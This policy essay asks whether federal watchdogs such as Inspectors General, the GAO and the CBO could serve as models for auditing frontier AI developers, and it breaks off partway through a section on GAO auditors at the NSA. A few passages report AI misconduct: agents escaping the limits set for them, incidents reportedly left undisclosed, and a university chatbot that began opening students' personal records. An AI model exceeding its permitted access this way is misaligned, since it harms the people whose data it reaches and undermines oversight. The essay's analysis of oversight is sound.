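# Inspectors General, the GAO and the CBO as models for auditing frontier AI developers

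## What problem were these watchdogs built to solve, and do AI developers pose a similar one?

The United States checks its executive branch with several permanent watchdogs. By law, an Inspector General (IG) works inside a federal department or agency, audits and investigates it, and reports to both its head and Congress. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits and investigates the executive branch from outside, on behalf of Congress. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) gives Congress budget and economic estimates that do not come from the President.

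Some people now want comparable scrutiny of frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. *Canadian experts back call for independent watchdogs* (Vennavally-Rao, September 2026) reported that more than 100 AI experts had signed a public letter asking for independent evaluators inside every such company. Whether the federal watchdogs are a good model for such scrutiny depends on what Congress created them to do.

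| Year | Law | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 1921 | Budget and Accounting Act | Created the GAO (the General Accounting Office until 2004) and, for the executive, a Bureau of the Budget |
| 1974 | Congressional Budget and Impoundment Control Act | Created the CBO, restricted the President's power to withhold money, and let the head of the GAO sue for its release |
| 1976 | Act creating an IG at the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW) | Gave a large domestic department an IG whom its own head could not abolish |
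| 1978 | Inspector General Act | Put IGs in 12 more departments and agencies |

The GAO was already half a century old in the 1970s, though popular accounts sometimes count it among that decade's reforms. Those reforms enlarged its role by giving it the power to sue and, through the 1978 Act, by requiring the new IGs to follow auditing standards set by the GAO's head, the Comptroller General.

### Why Congress thought it had lost track

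GAO (1980), an article by its analyst Judy Kopff, traced the IG idea to the case of Billie Sol Estes, a Texas businessman and convicted fraudster. Estes stored grain under a Department of Agriculture programme and had to file financial statements with the department, which showed his net worth rising from $6 million to $13 million in about six months. A suspicious official in Dallas sent the statements to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), where Estes's tax returns showed multi-million-dollar losses and no tax due. The IRS dropped the matter and never told Agriculture about the contradiction. Other agencies held other pieces of the evidence. The government acted only after the editor of a weekly paper in Pecos, Texas, ran articles in early 1962 suggesting that Estes had borrowed millions against fertiliser tanks that did not exist.

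The Secretary of Agriculture responded that year by putting the department's auditors and investigators under one "Inspector General". No statute protected the office, and in 1974 a later Secretary, Earl Butz, abolished it.

By then federal programmes had grown enormously, and HEW alone ran about 300 of them at roughly $118 billion a year. Representative L. H. Fountain, whose House subcommittee had investigated the Estes affair, turned to HEW in 1974 and 1975. He found a department of more than 129,000 permanent full-time staff with ten investigators in its central unit and a ten-year backlog of cases. The investigators also lacked independence, and managers who received a damaging report had little reason to act on it because doing so would expose their own failures. Hiring more investigators would therefore not have been enough. Congress gave HEW a statutory IG in 1976 over the department's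 objections. According to *A Brief History of the HHS Office of Inspector General* (Nowolinski, 2001), the sponsors eased its passage by attaching it to an uncontroversial bill that gave federal land to a Shriners' hospital for children. A memorandum in the Ford Library covers both the 1946 property transfer and Medicaid fraud.

Fountain's hearings in 1977 found the same faults elsewhere. Some auditors reported to the officials whose programmes they were reviewing. Some investigators had orders to stay away from suspected irregularities or to drop an inquiry. All 12 bodies covered by the 1978 bill opposed it, partly because, according to Nowolinski, they worried that audits might show an agency could manage on less money. The worry had some basis. When HEW's first IG reported annual losses of up to $7.4 billion, some members of Congress suggested cutting the department's budget by the same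 amount. Congress passed the bill anyway. On the day of the House vote, Representative Don Fuqua argued that the government had become "far too large for Congress to effectively police it" without an on-site watchdog.

The CBO came out of a different quarrel. President Nixon had been refusing to spend money that Congress had appropriated, a practice known as impoundment. Wehle and Garrity (2021), in *Executive Accountability Legislation from Watergate to Trump—and Beyond*, put the withheld share at 17 to 20 per cent of all appropriated funds in each year from 1971 to 1974. The most provocative case concerned water pollution. Nixon vetoed the law, Congress overrode the veto, and Nixon held back the money regardless, which amounted to a second veto that nobody could override. The 1974 Act was the answer: a procedure the President must follow before withholding funds, and a budget office of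 Congress's own. The Supreme Court ruled against Nixon's position on the water money only in 1975, in *Train v. City of New York*. (Wehle and Garrity place the ruling before the Act, but the dates run the other way.)

### How much of this was Watergate?

The Watergate scandal, over a break-in at Democratic Party headquarters and its cover-up, ended Nixon's presidency in August 1974. It had less influence on the 1978 Inspector General Act, at least on its design, than the Act's reputation suggests. In *The Case for More Independent and Effective Inspectors General*, Eichenthal, Lang and Feldman (2026) call the Act one of a series of responses to Watergate. Wehle and Garrity go further, crediting the Watergate investigations with exposing the mismanagement and weak internal investigators that the Act addressed. But they cite an earlier edition of the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory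 Inspectors General in the Federal Government*, and the current edition (2026) traces those findings to the congressional inquiry into the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW).

The list of agencies covered by the 1978 Act is also evidence against a Watergate origin. Nixon had carried out his abuses through the FBI, part of the Justice Department, and the IRS, part of the Treasury. If Congress had mainly wanted to stop another Nixon, it would presumably have started with those two departments. But the Act left out both, along with State and Defense, and Congress did not add IGs for Justice and the Treasury until 1988.

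Watergate helps explain why the bill became law. Nowolinski describes the scandal as the final blow to public confidence in federal agencies. Federal News Network's *Inspectors general, a good-government 'experiment,' celebrate 40 years of oversight* reports that President Carter saw the Act as an olive branch to a public still reeling from the resignation. Stuart Eizenstat, Carter's chief domestic policy adviser, recalls a more ordinary reason too: Carter wanted authority to reorganise the executive branch, and accepted IGs to win the support of Representative Jack Brooks (Eizenstat (2019), in *Jimmy Carter and Civil Service Reform*, gives the bargain a single sentence). The 1974 Act grew out of a dispute over impoundment that had been running for years before Nixon fell. Watergate weakened the President's hand in that dispute but did not cause it.

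Congress created the IGs mainly to counter fraud, waste and managers' reluctance to learn about problems. The design was not meant to withstand a determined chief executive, which matters for anyone who borrows it.

### Audit, investigation, evaluation, independence

A federal audit examines a whole programme or operation against a standard, to determine whether the agency followed the law, whether its controls work, or whether the programme achieves what it should. An investigation examines whether particular employees, contractors or grant recipients broke the rules. An evaluation (or inspection) usually assesses how well one aspect of a programme works, or one facility such as a prison or hospital. According to the Congressional Research Service, audits have heavier requirements for evidence and documentation, while evaluations allow more choice of method.

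Audits and evaluations produce different kinds of findings. The Niskanen Center, a think tank, compared reports from the IG at HEW's successor, the Department of Health and Human Services. One audit found that contracts lacked required cybersecurity language. One evaluation found that fewer than one in five Medicare enrollees with opioid use disorder had received medication for it. An office that produced only compliance findings like the first could miss a good deal, including whether patients get treatment.

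Elmer Staats, Comptroller General at the time of the 1977 hearings, worried about a similar imbalance. He expected investigations, which catch fraud after it happens, to draw staff away from audits, which help prevent it. He wanted the new offices to have "Auditor" in their name.

In AI, "evaluation" usually means something narrower, a test of what a model can do or how it behaves. An evaluator who runs such tests may never look at how the company makes decisions. Federal-style auditors would examine whether staff carried out the safety checks the company had promised and whether managers acted on the results. Investigators would try to find out who switched off a safeguard.

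A watchdog is independent if the people it examines cannot control it. The Senate committee behind the 1978 Act saw an "inherent conflict of interest" in letting officials supervise audits of their own programmes. For Eichenthal and colleagues, independence depends on who appoints the watchdog, who can remove it, who sets its budget and whom it reports to. The Department of Agriculture's first inspector general had a title and a staff but still lost the office through a Secretary's decision.

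### Where AI developers resemble the agencies

Congress depended on agency managers to report their own agencies' failures. The Senate committee thought this unwise because evidence of waste or wrongdoing may embarrass the agency head personally or undercut support in Congress for the head's other programmes. As a result, managers "do not always identify or come forward with evidence of failings". An AI developer's executives have similar reasons to keep quiet about failures, which could embarrass them or weaken support from customers and investors.

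Outsiders depend on AI developers for information about their models. Leading developers test their models and publish technical reports, but they largely choose what to test and publish. Miles Brundage, who worked at OpenAI until October 2024, said in Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) that no one forces the companies to work with outside experts and that "they kind of write their own rules". David Duvenaud, who once led an alignment evaluations team at Anthropic, told Vennavally-Rao that OpenAI had not disclosed all of its loss-of-control incidents, in which AI agents escaped the limits set for them. Leicht's *Send Them In* says that letters from lawmakers do not solve this problem, because companies reply and their own employees disavow the reply shortly afterwards.

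Concealment is only part of the problem. In *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI*, August (2026) describes auditing a university chatbot that was meant to answer general questions about the calendar but had begun opening students' personal records. The engineers saw this in the access logs and fixed it. They hid nothing, but no rule required a record of the incident and nobody had the job of keeping one, so the university learned nothing it could pass on. The Estes affair was similar, in that several offices each held a fact and none had the job of putting them together. The university is not a frontier developer, but August, who audits AI systems for a living, reports that most organisations have no such incident records.

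AI developers resemble HEW less closely in secrecy and technical difficulty. HEW's work was more sprawling than secret, and once its IG had staff and access to the files, it had workable methods. One early project used computers to screen Medicaid providers' charges for improper billing, and another used them to look for ineligible welfare payments. At an AI developer, much of what matters is a commercial or security secret, including models that the company uses internally before any release. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that methods for evaluating AI systems are developing more slowly than the systems themselves. AI developers therefore pose a harder technical problem than HEW did, because an auditor with full access to a frontier model, unlike an IG with a ledger, can still be unsure what it would do in circumstances that no one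 has tested.

Insiders who speak up also risk their jobs. Representative John Wydler remarked in the 1970s that everyone has a theoretical right to criticise the boss, but that the boss will then wish you success in your next job. An IG was meant to be able to criticise the boss and keep the job. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, cites recent firings at OpenAI to argue that staff at AI companies face the same risk. Koch helps AI whistleblowers and writes as an advocate, so the firings need a fuller account than an opinion piece can give. Still, it is hard to dispute that staff have an incentive to stay quiet, and Duvenaud wants outside evaluators to be protected from retaliation too.

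### Where the comparison first breaks down

Congress creates each federal agency by law, sets its purposes and votes its budget. An auditor who finds public money going elsewhere has therefore found a breach of the terms Congress set, and would naturally report it to Congress. An AI developer, by contrast, spends its investors' and customers' money, and may waste as much as its owners will tolerate. The signatories of the September letter are worried about harm to people outside the company, who have no say in its decisions.

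An IG for an AI developer would therefore lack a public body entitled to its reports and a public rule to audit against, both of which HEW's IG had from the first day. If the company writes the rule, an audit can establish whether the company kept to its own policy, but the company can change that policy. Legislation could supply both the public body and the rule, but it would have to create the kind of relationship with the developer that Congress already had with HEW.

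### Has anyone proposed an inspector general for AI developers?

No one appears to have published a developed proposal for auditing AI developers on the model of these watchdogs, though several ideas come close. *AGI labs need an internal audit function* (2023) argues for a permanent team that assesses a developer's risk management, stays independent of senior management, reports to the board and serves as a contact point for whistleblowers. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) works through the practical choices in light of the assurance that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks companies to give their boards. Such a team would work inside the organisation, as an IG does, but its reports would go no further than the board.

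*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Brundage and more than 30 others, proposes that third parties verify developers' safety and security claims using "deep, secure access to non-public information". The audits would cover internal use of models, information security and how a company makes safety decisions, as well as released products. Leicht wants the US government to secure that kind of access for outside evaluators, both to investigate incidents and to oversee safety practices before anything goes wrong.

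A Lawfare article from the time when SB 1047, California's 2024 frontier AI bill, was vetoed comes closest in spirit to the IG. It suggests that the people inside a developer who are responsible for the public benefit should be shielded from the profit motive and the company hierarchy, with protections modelled on those of independent federal agencies. But it draws on independent agencies in general rather than on the IG in particular, who works inside an organisation and must also report outside it.

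*Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* (Ough, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give a team of outside evaluators desks, access badges and the right to publish key findings without the company's editorial control, and that the heads of OpenAI and xAI expressed support within hours. On paper, the right to publish is strong because it lets the evaluators bypass management and inform the public directly. But Amodei made the commitment unilaterally, and unless a law or an enforceable contract backs it, the evaluators will have much the same lack of legal protection as Agriculture's inspector general had in 1962.

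## How does a federal Inspector General work?

An IG works under the general supervision of the agency head but reports the agency's problems to Congress without needing the head's approval. In 1977 the Labor Department's comptroller, Al Zuck, objected that direct reporting would disrupt "a smooth-working management team", and that the GAO could already tell Congress what it needed to know. *Challenges to the Independence of Inspectors General in Robust Congressional Oversight* (Laguarda, 2021) explains that Congress insisted on direct reporting because it feared interference from the executive branch. Sherman Funk, who served as IG at the Departments of Commerce and State, later called the job "straddling a barbed wire fence". He said Congress suspected IGs of selling out to management, while managers suspected them of leaking to Congress every day.

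The agency head is in the building and Congress is not. Most of the Inspector General Act's rules are there to stop the nearer master from becoming the only one. Congress has substantially amended the Act four times since 1978:

- In 1988 it extended IGs to smaller federal bodies, gave the larger offices separate appropriations and required outside reviews of their work.
- In 2008 it created a council of IGs, guaranteed them independent legal advice and required advance notice of removals.
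- In 2016 it widened their access to records.
- In 2022 it demanded fuller reasons for removals and limited who could fill a vacancy.

### Appointment and removal

The President nominates the IG of a large department or agency, and the Senate confirms the choice. By law, both must ignore party and consider only integrity and proven ability in fields such as auditing, law and investigation. This rule guards against patronage, but only the President and the senators enforce it. The council of IGs recommends candidates, but the President doesn't have to pick one of them.

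Under the Act, now part of the U.S. Code, an IG reports only to the agency head or the head's deputy, and so doesn't answer to the managers under review, unlike some of the auditors in Fountain's hearings. Neither the head nor the deputy may stop the IG from starting or finishing an audit or investigation, or from issuing a subpoena. Congress also set these IGs' pay by formula and banned cash bonuses for all IGs under the Act, so an agency head cannot pay an IG more for being lenient.

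IGs have weaker protection against removal. The President may dismiss an IG for any reason, but must explain the decision in writing to both Houses of Congress at least 30 days beforehand. Before 2022 the President had to give only "reasons", but the amended law requires a "substantive rationale, including detailed and case-specific reasons" (quoted in Congressional Research Service, 2025). The President must also disclose any inquiry into the IG's own conduct that bears on the removal. The notice gives Congress a month to object, but Congress cannot veto the removal. In January 2025 the President removed IGs en masse without sending any notice.

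In 2022 Congress also closed two ways of getting around the notice. A President could have put an IG on leave the day the notice went out, which would have kept the IG from working during the notice period. The President may now do this during those 30 days only if the IG's presence poses one of a few specified threats. A President could also have filled the vacancy with a loyalist from elsewhere. Now the IG's first assistant takes over automatically, and any substitute must have worked in an IG's office for at least 90 of the previous 365 days, which is a short time but ensures some experience of the work.

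### Who has an IG, and of what kind

The Congressional Research Service counted 70 statutory IGs in July 2026. The Inspector General Act covers 33 in large "establishments" and 30 in designated federal entities, smaller bodies that often have a board. The other seven work under separate laws, two in intelligence and five in agencies that belong to Congress.

| Where the IG works | Number | Who appoints | Who can remove | Money |
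|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large departments and agencies | 33 | President, with Senate consent | President | Separate appropriation |
| Designated federal entities | 30 | Head or board of the entity | Head, or two thirds of the board | Part of the entity's appropriation |
| Central Intelligence Agency; the intelligence community as a whole | 2 | President, with Senate consent | President | Separate appropriation |
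| Agencies of Congress, including the GAO | 5 | Head of the agency | Head of the agency | Part of the agency's appropriation |

Half of all IGs are appointed by the head of the body they audit. They are the closer precedent for a company, which has no President and Senate above it to appoint an IG. Designated federal entities include the Securities and Exchange Commission, the Smithsonian Institution and a few federally owned corporations such as Amtrak, the passenger railway.

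Congress partly offset this closeness with stronger removal rules. Where a board runs the entity, two thirds of its members must agree in writing to remove the IG, and Congress must still get 30 days' notice. The Capitol Police Board must vote unanimously to remove its IG. At the Postal Service, at least seven of the nine governors and three commissioners from the separate Postal Regulatory Commission must agree in writing, and they need a cause such as malfeasance or neglect of duty. The postal IG also serves a renewable seven-year term, whereas most IGs have no fixed term.

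A two-thirds rule protects an IG from one angry chairman but does much less when a report embarrasses the whole board. The Postal Service's rule offers better protection in both cases because it involves people from outside the board and doesn't allow dismissal merely because the governors disliked a finding.

People disagree about whether it helps to have someone outside the audited body appoint its IG. Gary Kepplinger, then the GAO's general counsel, argued in 2009 that an auditor is more independent the further its appointer is from the audited body. Congress seems to have agreed at least some of the time. It gave the President the power to appoint the IGs of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation in 1993, the Tennessee Valley Authority in 2000, and the National Security Agency and National Reconnaissance Office in 2014, all of which had previously appointed their own. Critics reply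 that presidential appointment can politicise the post, and slow confirmations leave offices under acting IGs for long periods. People also disagree about requiring a cause for removal, which would hinder political dismissals but might also protect an IG who is bad at the job.

Congress has sometimes created special IGs, who are temporary and oversee a subject rather than an agency. The special IG for Afghanistan's reconstruction could examine all federal spending on it, while the Defense Department's IG could examine only that department's share. No special IG is operating now.

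### Money, staff and lawyers

An agency head who cannot easily remove an IG might try to underfund the office instead. Under the U.S. Code, the IG therefore sends the agency head a separate budget estimate. The agency head forwards a request to the President with any comments from the IG. The President's budget must show Congress both the IG's original figure and the President's proposed amount. If the IG concludes that the President's figure would "substantially inhibit" the office's work, the budget must include that comment too.

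The IG's budget request is not binding. The agency head and the President can cut it, but they are supposed to make the cuts visible to Congress. In 2018, the minority staff of a Senate committee questioned whether the President was following these disclosure rules consistently.

The 33 large offices hold the money Congress votes them in their own accounts, so a department cannot quietly move it elsewhere. An entity's IG has less protection because its money is in the entity's account.

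IGs hire their own staff. The host agency must provide office space and equipment; otherwise, it could hinder audits by withholding them. An IG must get legal advice from a lawyer who reports to that IG or to another IG. Without this rule, the agency's lawyers, who work for the agency head, could be advising the IG on which documents an auditor may see.

### Access to records, and confidential complaints

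The Inspector General Act of 1978 gave IGs a right of access to all agency records, but other statutes restrict the disclosure of some information, such as credit reports and wiretapped communications. In July 2015, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that department officials could rely on such statutes to withhold records from the department's IG. Von Spakovsky and Seibler argued in *The Obama Administration's Defiance of Inspectors General*, a paper from the conservative Heritage Foundation, that the opinion let officials evade investigation of their own conduct.

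The 2016 amendments settled the matter in the IGs' favour. IGs now have timely access to all materials available to the agency that relate to its programmes, "notwithstanding any other provision of law", unless a statute expressly names the IG and limits the IG's access. A general secrecy law is no longer enough to justify withholding records. For grand jury material, the Attorney General must decide on a request within 15 days and explain any refusal to committees of Congress, though the Justice Department's own IG does not have to make a request. Anyone drafting access terms for an auditor at an AI developer could learn from this dispute, in which a right to "all records" proved narrower than it seemed until Congress specified what should happen when another confidentiality rule conflicted with it.

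If an agency still refuses, the IG reports the refusal to the agency head and later to Congress. The IG cannot subpoena the agency, because the law requires IGs to use other means with federal bodies. IGs can subpoena documents, electronic data and physical objects from outsiders such as contractors and grant recipients, and a federal court can enforce those subpoenas. This power is important for an office like the one at HEW, because private providers would have held much of the evidence of improper billing.

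Employees can help an IG work out which records to examine, and they can complain to the office in confidence. The U.S. Code bars the office from giving Congress or the public information that identifies a whistleblower without that person's consent. Most IGs must also designate a coordinator who tells employees about their rights against retaliation but may not act as their lawyer or advocate. When an IG finds retaliation, the IG must describe it in the office's next report to Congress, including what consequences, if any, the agency imposed on the official responsible.

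### Getting the findings out

Each IG under the Act completes one report on the office's work by 30 April and another by 31 October each year. The agency head has 30 days to send each report to Congress, and may add comments but not change the text. The report becomes available to the public within another 60 days. It covers serious problems and earlier recommendations that the agency has not carried out. It must also describe any audit that the office closed without publishing and any attempt to interfere with the office, including by restricting its budget or delaying its access to information.

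An IG who learns of "particularly serious or flagrant" problems must report them to the agency head immediately rather than wait for the next semiannual report. The head must pass the report to Congress unaltered within seven calendar days. This procedure, known as the seven-day letter, prevents the head from withholding bad news from Congress. The threat of a letter presumably also gives the head a strong reason to fix the problem first, or at least to prepare a response.

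Ordinary findings reach the public faster than the twice-yearly reports do. An IG must post audits, evaluations and recommendations for corrective action on the office's website within three days of giving the agency the final version, so a manager cannot keep a critical report from the public. The rule does not permit releasing information that another law keeps secret, and it does not cover all seven of the IGs who work under separate laws.

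IGs' ability to meet their duty to publish also depends on funding for their websites. The council of IGs runs a joint site, oversight.gov, and hosts the sites of several individual offices. In September 2025 the White House budget office declined to release the council's funds, and those sites went offline until it made money available in November. In the meantime, many agencies' reports and some of the web forms for reporting fraud were hard to find.

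### A complaint about hospital waiting times

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs hospitals for military veterans, and its IG has examined their waiting times. The IG's office investigated allegations that employees at the medical centre in Salisbury, North Carolina, were manipulating recorded waiting times to meet scheduling targets. It published a summary of the investigation on 4 October 2016.

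Even a complete answer about Salisbury would not have shown whether patients elsewhere were waiting too long, or whether the VA's figures were reliable. Those questions required an audit, and on 2 March 2017 the IG published one on waiting-time data and access to care across the VA's mid-Atlantic regional network, which includes Salisbury.

The law gave the IG three days from that date to put any recommendations online. The VA had six months, until early September 2017, to decide what to do about each one, and until March 2018 to finish acting on it. The IG would have to list any unfinished action in every twice-yearly report until the VA completed it.

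IGs can also make return visits to check an agency's claim that it has carried out a recommendation. A week after the mid-Atlantic audit, the same office published an inspection of the VA's services in Anchorage, Alaska, which followed up earlier concerns about scheduling, staffing and the quality of care.

### What an IG cannot do

The IG could not have ordered the VA to change anything at any point in that timetable. An IG can recommend changes, but the agency decides whether to make them. If managers decide that a recommendation needs no action, the law then treats the matter as finished. The IG can tell Congress and the public that the decision was a poor one, but cannot overturn it.

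IGs also cannot punish wrongdoing themselves. An IG with reasonable grounds to suspect a federal crime must promptly tell the Attorney General, and prosecutors decide whether to bring charges. Many IG investigators can carry firearms and make arrests, but they do so under the Attorney General's authority. The Attorney General can withdraw these powers if an office breaks the guidelines, and courts cannot review that decision.

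IGs may not run programmes either. Congress barred agencies from transferring "program operating responsibilities" to them, since an auditor who helps to run a programme ends up auditing their own work. No law defines the phrase, though, and Laguarda argues that IGs have gradually taken on such responsibilities. The Department of Transportation's IG, for example, gives top priority to investigating crimes that cause death or serious injury, and describes this as complementing the department's own enforcement of its rules. The work is worth doing, but Laguarda objects that the department or prosecutors could do it, and that an IG who joins the agency in pursuing outsiders becomes less able to judge the agency. Recent administrations of both parties have also asked IGs to help develop anti-fraud programmes, which the IGs may later have to criticise. An AI developer's auditor would face a similar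 problem if engineers asked for help designing a safety test.

Most IGs cannot compel testimony. They can put a willing witness under oath, but their general subpoena power covers only documents and objects. A current employee who refuses to talk may risk losing their job, but a former employee can usually decline. This could be a serious gap in the AI industry, where researchers often move between rival companies.

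Some agency heads can stop an IG's review. The Attorney General can halt an audit, investigation or subpoena by the Justice Department's IG if it requires sensitive information about matters such as undercover operations, confidential sources or intelligence. Under the U.S. Code, the Attorney General must first determine that stopping the work is necessary to prevent disclosure of that information or significant harm to the national interest. The Secretary of Defense has a comparable power over the IGs of four intelligence agencies in the Defense Department, and the Postal Service's governors have a comparable power over the Postal Service's IG.

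These powers could destroy the IG's independence if their holders used them in secret. The Attorney General must therefore give the IG written reasons for using them, and the IG must send those reasons to committees of Congress within 30 days. Under the U.S. Code, the Secretary of Defense has seven days to explain a prohibition to the committees that oversee defence and intelligence, and the IG can send them a reply. AI developers also hold secrets that could do harm if leaked, and would probably want some power to stop an auditor. The federal rules sensibly require anyone who uses such a power to explain why to somebody outside the organisation.

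### Who checks the inspectors general?

Every IG office that conducts audits must undergo peer review by another federal audit body, usually a different IG's office, which examines its quality controls and its compliance with the GAO's auditing standards. The U.S. Code reserves this work for federal auditors, so an agency cannot hire a private firm to discredit its IG. Each IG attaches the results to the twice-yearly report and lists any reviewers' recommendations that the office has not carried out. An office could pass every review without auditing anything important. The Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, has complained that reviewers check whether an office followed the standards and not whether its work was good.

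The Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency (CIGIE) coordinates the reviews. Its members are all the statutory IGs and officials from bodies such as the FBI and the Office of Government Ethics. It trains auditors and investigators, sets standards for investigations and evaluations, settles disputes over which IG should handle a case, and reports on problems that several agencies share. The members elect an IG as chair for two years, but a senior official of the White House budget office is the executive chair and presides over meetings. Most of the council's money comes from the IGs' budgets. The IGs have repeatedly asked Congress to fund its operations directly, so far without success.

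Accusations against an IG go to the council's Integrity Committee, whose six members are four IGs, an FBI official and the director of the Office of Government Ethics. The U.S. Code sets the deadlines. Representatives of the Justice Department, the Office of Special Counsel (which handles whistleblower cases) and the committee have seven days to decide which of the three should take an allegation. If the committee takes it, the members normally have 30 days to decide whether to investigate, and the investigation should end within another 150 days. If it takes longer, the committee's chair must brief Congress every 30 days until it ends.

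Since 2022, the committee's chair has also had to act immediately on learning of "particularly serious or flagrant" problems inside an IG's office, the same threshold that triggers a seven-day letter about an agency. Members of Congress have still doubted that the committee's procedures are fair and open enough. At the request of members of the House oversight committee, the GAO studied those procedures and in May 2026 recommended more consistent reporting.

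The committee cannot discipline anyone. It sends its findings and recommendations to Congress and to the person who decides what to do, who is the President or, for a designated federal entity, the entity's head. Fellow professionals therefore review misconduct allegations against an IG, but the final decision is made by someone whose administration or organisation the IG has been auditing.

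## How do the GAO and the CBO check the executive from outside?

The President can dismiss an IG but not the Comptroller General, who heads the GAO, and has no say in who runs the CBO. The GAO and the CBO both belong to Congress, which protects them from the officials they check. But because they are outside the executive branch, they rely on agencies for information and on Congress to act on the results.

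### Choosing and removing the Comptroller General

The President nominates the Comptroller General and the Senate confirms the choice. Under the U.S. Code, the Comptroller General serves a single 15-year term, which is longer than any President can serve, and so has no reason to seek favor in the hope of reappointment.

When the post of Comptroller General becomes vacant, a commission of ten congressional leaders from both parties recommends at least three candidates. A party that controls both chambers holds six of the ten seats. The President may ask for more names, and the law does not expressly require that the nominee come from the list. The National Taxpayers Union's *Selecting the Next Comptroller General* describes the procedure as a safeguard for the GAO's independence, because it requires cooperation between the parties, the two chambers and the two branches.

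That cooperation has been patchy. Krawzak (2026) recounts in *Bipartisan process for picking GAO chief breaks down* that the first commission, in 1981, agreed on eight names, from which President Reagan chose Charles Bowsher. After Bowsher left in 1996, Republicans and Democrats could not agree and sent President Clinton separate lists. Clinton nominated David Walker, who was on both lists and on Clinton's own, but the Senate confirmed Walker only after the post had been vacant for more than two years. The commission split again before President Obama nominated Gene Dodaro in 2010, and in November 2026 Republican leaders bypassed the commission.

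Congress has never removed a Comptroller General, but it can do so by impeachment or by joint resolution. Removal by joint resolution requires notice and a chance for a hearing, and is allowed only for permanent disability, inefficiency, neglect of duty, malfeasance, or a felony or conduct involving moral turpitude. The President cannot dismiss a Comptroller General but can veto the joint resolution, which Congress can override only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

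### Who decides what the GAO examines?

By law, the GAO evaluates a federal programme when either chamber of Congress orders it, when a committee with jurisdiction asks, or when the Comptroller General decides to. In practice, Congress sets almost the whole agenda: 96 per cent of the GAO's audit resources in the 2025 fiscal year went to work that Congress requested or required, according to its *Performance and Accountability Report*. About half of the GAO's work comes from requirements in legislation and most of the rest from requests by committee leaders (GAO, 2025).

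The GAO's protocols for dealing with Congress give first priority to work required by law, then to requests from party and committee leaders, then to those from individual members. Requests from the minority party's leaders rank equally with the majority's, so the minority can get an audit even though it usually cannot call a hearing or issue a subpoena.

The member of Congress who requests the work discusses the questions and timetable with the GAO but does not choose the methods or findings. After collecting evidence, the auditors meet officials from the audited agency to check the facts. The agency then usually gets up to 30 days to comment on a draft. It cannot edit the report, but the GAO publishes the substance of its comments alongside the GAO's assessment of them. The member who requested the report may delay its public release by up to 30 days, but nobody has this option when legislation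 required the work.

The GAO can start work on its own initiative, but it reserves only a small part of its resources for this, so a subject that interests nobody in Congress may go unexamined for years.

### A right to records, and how to enforce it

Every agency must give the Comptroller General the information the GAO requires about its activities, organisation and finances. The U.S. Code's *Availability of information and inspection of records* sets out what happens if an agency does not produce a record within a reasonable time:

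1. The Comptroller General writes to the agency head, stating the legal authority for the inspection and the reason for it.
2. The agency head has 20 days to respond, and must describe any record the agency is withholding and explain why.
3. If the GAO still cannot see the record, the Comptroller General may report the refusal to the President, the White House budget director, the Attorney General, the agency head and Congress.
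4. After another 20 days, the Comptroller General may sue the agency head in the federal district court in Washington. The court can punish anyone who disobeys its order for contempt.

An IG whose agency refuses access has no such right to sue, and can only report the refusal. But an IG's right of access overrides general secrecy laws, while the GAO's power to sue has three exceptions. The Comptroller General cannot sue over records of activities that the President designates as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence, or over records that a statute specifically exempts from disclosure to the GAO. Under the third, broader exception, the President or the budget director can block a suit by certifying that disclosure could substantially impair the government's operations, provided the record also falls under the freedom-of-information exemptions for internal deliberations or law enforcement.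 Neither may delegate the decision, and whoever makes it must give Congress a complete explanation.

The same law requires the GAO to keep a record as confidential as the agency would have to, and GAO staff face the same statutory penalties for unauthorised disclosure as the agency's own employees. The law does not, however, allow anyone to withhold information from Congress. AI developers worry that outsiders might leak trade secrets or details of a dangerous capability, and the GAO's confidentiality rule seems a good starting point for addressing that.

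### Walker v. Cheney

The GAO's best-known attempt to enforce its access rights failed. In 2001 Vice President Dick Cheney chaired a task force on national energy policy, and two Democratic members of the House asked the GAO to find out whom the task force had been meeting. Cheney refused to hand over the records. Walker, then the Comptroller General, took the steps the statute required and sued on 22 February 2002.

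Judge John Bates dismissed the case on 9 December without deciding whether Walker was entitled to the records. The Constitution allows federal courts to hear a case only if the person suing has suffered an injury of their own. CBS News' *Judge Cans GAO Lawsuit Against Veep* reported that Bates wrote that Walker lacked the "personal, concrete and particularized injury required". Any injury belonged to Congress, and neither chamber nor any committee had subpoenaed the records or authorised the suit.

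*Flaws in the District Court Decision in GAO’s Lawsuit*, a rebuttal among House documents, argued that by the court's reasoning the Attorney General could not enforce criminal law either, since the interest in doing so is just as "institutional" as the GAO's. The comparison is a little unfair, because an Attorney General enforces the law for the executive branch, whereas Walker was asking a court to settle a dispute between Congress and the executive, which judges have traditionally avoided. But Congress had expressly given the Comptroller General the power to sue, and that power seems to have no purpose if the Comptroller General could never have standing to use it.

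Walker announced in February 2003 that the GAO would not appeal. The Congressional Research Service's *Walker v. Cheney* warned that the decision could significantly limit the GAO's leverage over the executive. A single trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts, but an agency that refuses a request now knows that the GAO's last step, a lawsuit, may fail. In 2017 Congress amended the law to confirm that the Comptroller General's authority to obtain records includes bringing civil actions, and told courts to recognise that authority. The amendment answers the complaint that Congress had not authorised the suit, but it may not satisfy the constitutional requirement of an injury, which Congress cannot waive.

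### The auditors who lived at the National Security Agency

The GAO has sometimes placed staff where the work was happening. During the Vietnam War, it ran an office in Saigon to monitor military spending and foreign aid. It has also had staff at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. This is a closer precedent for AI because the NSA is among the most secretive and technically demanding bodies in the government.

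According to a 1994 memorandum to the Director of Central Intelligence, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, the GAO kept "a team permanently in residence at NSA", and the two organisations were in nearly continuous contact. The NSA's practice was to give the team the documents it asked for, including classified budget books, provided that the request supported a valid audit or investigation and the recipients had the right clearances and secure storage.

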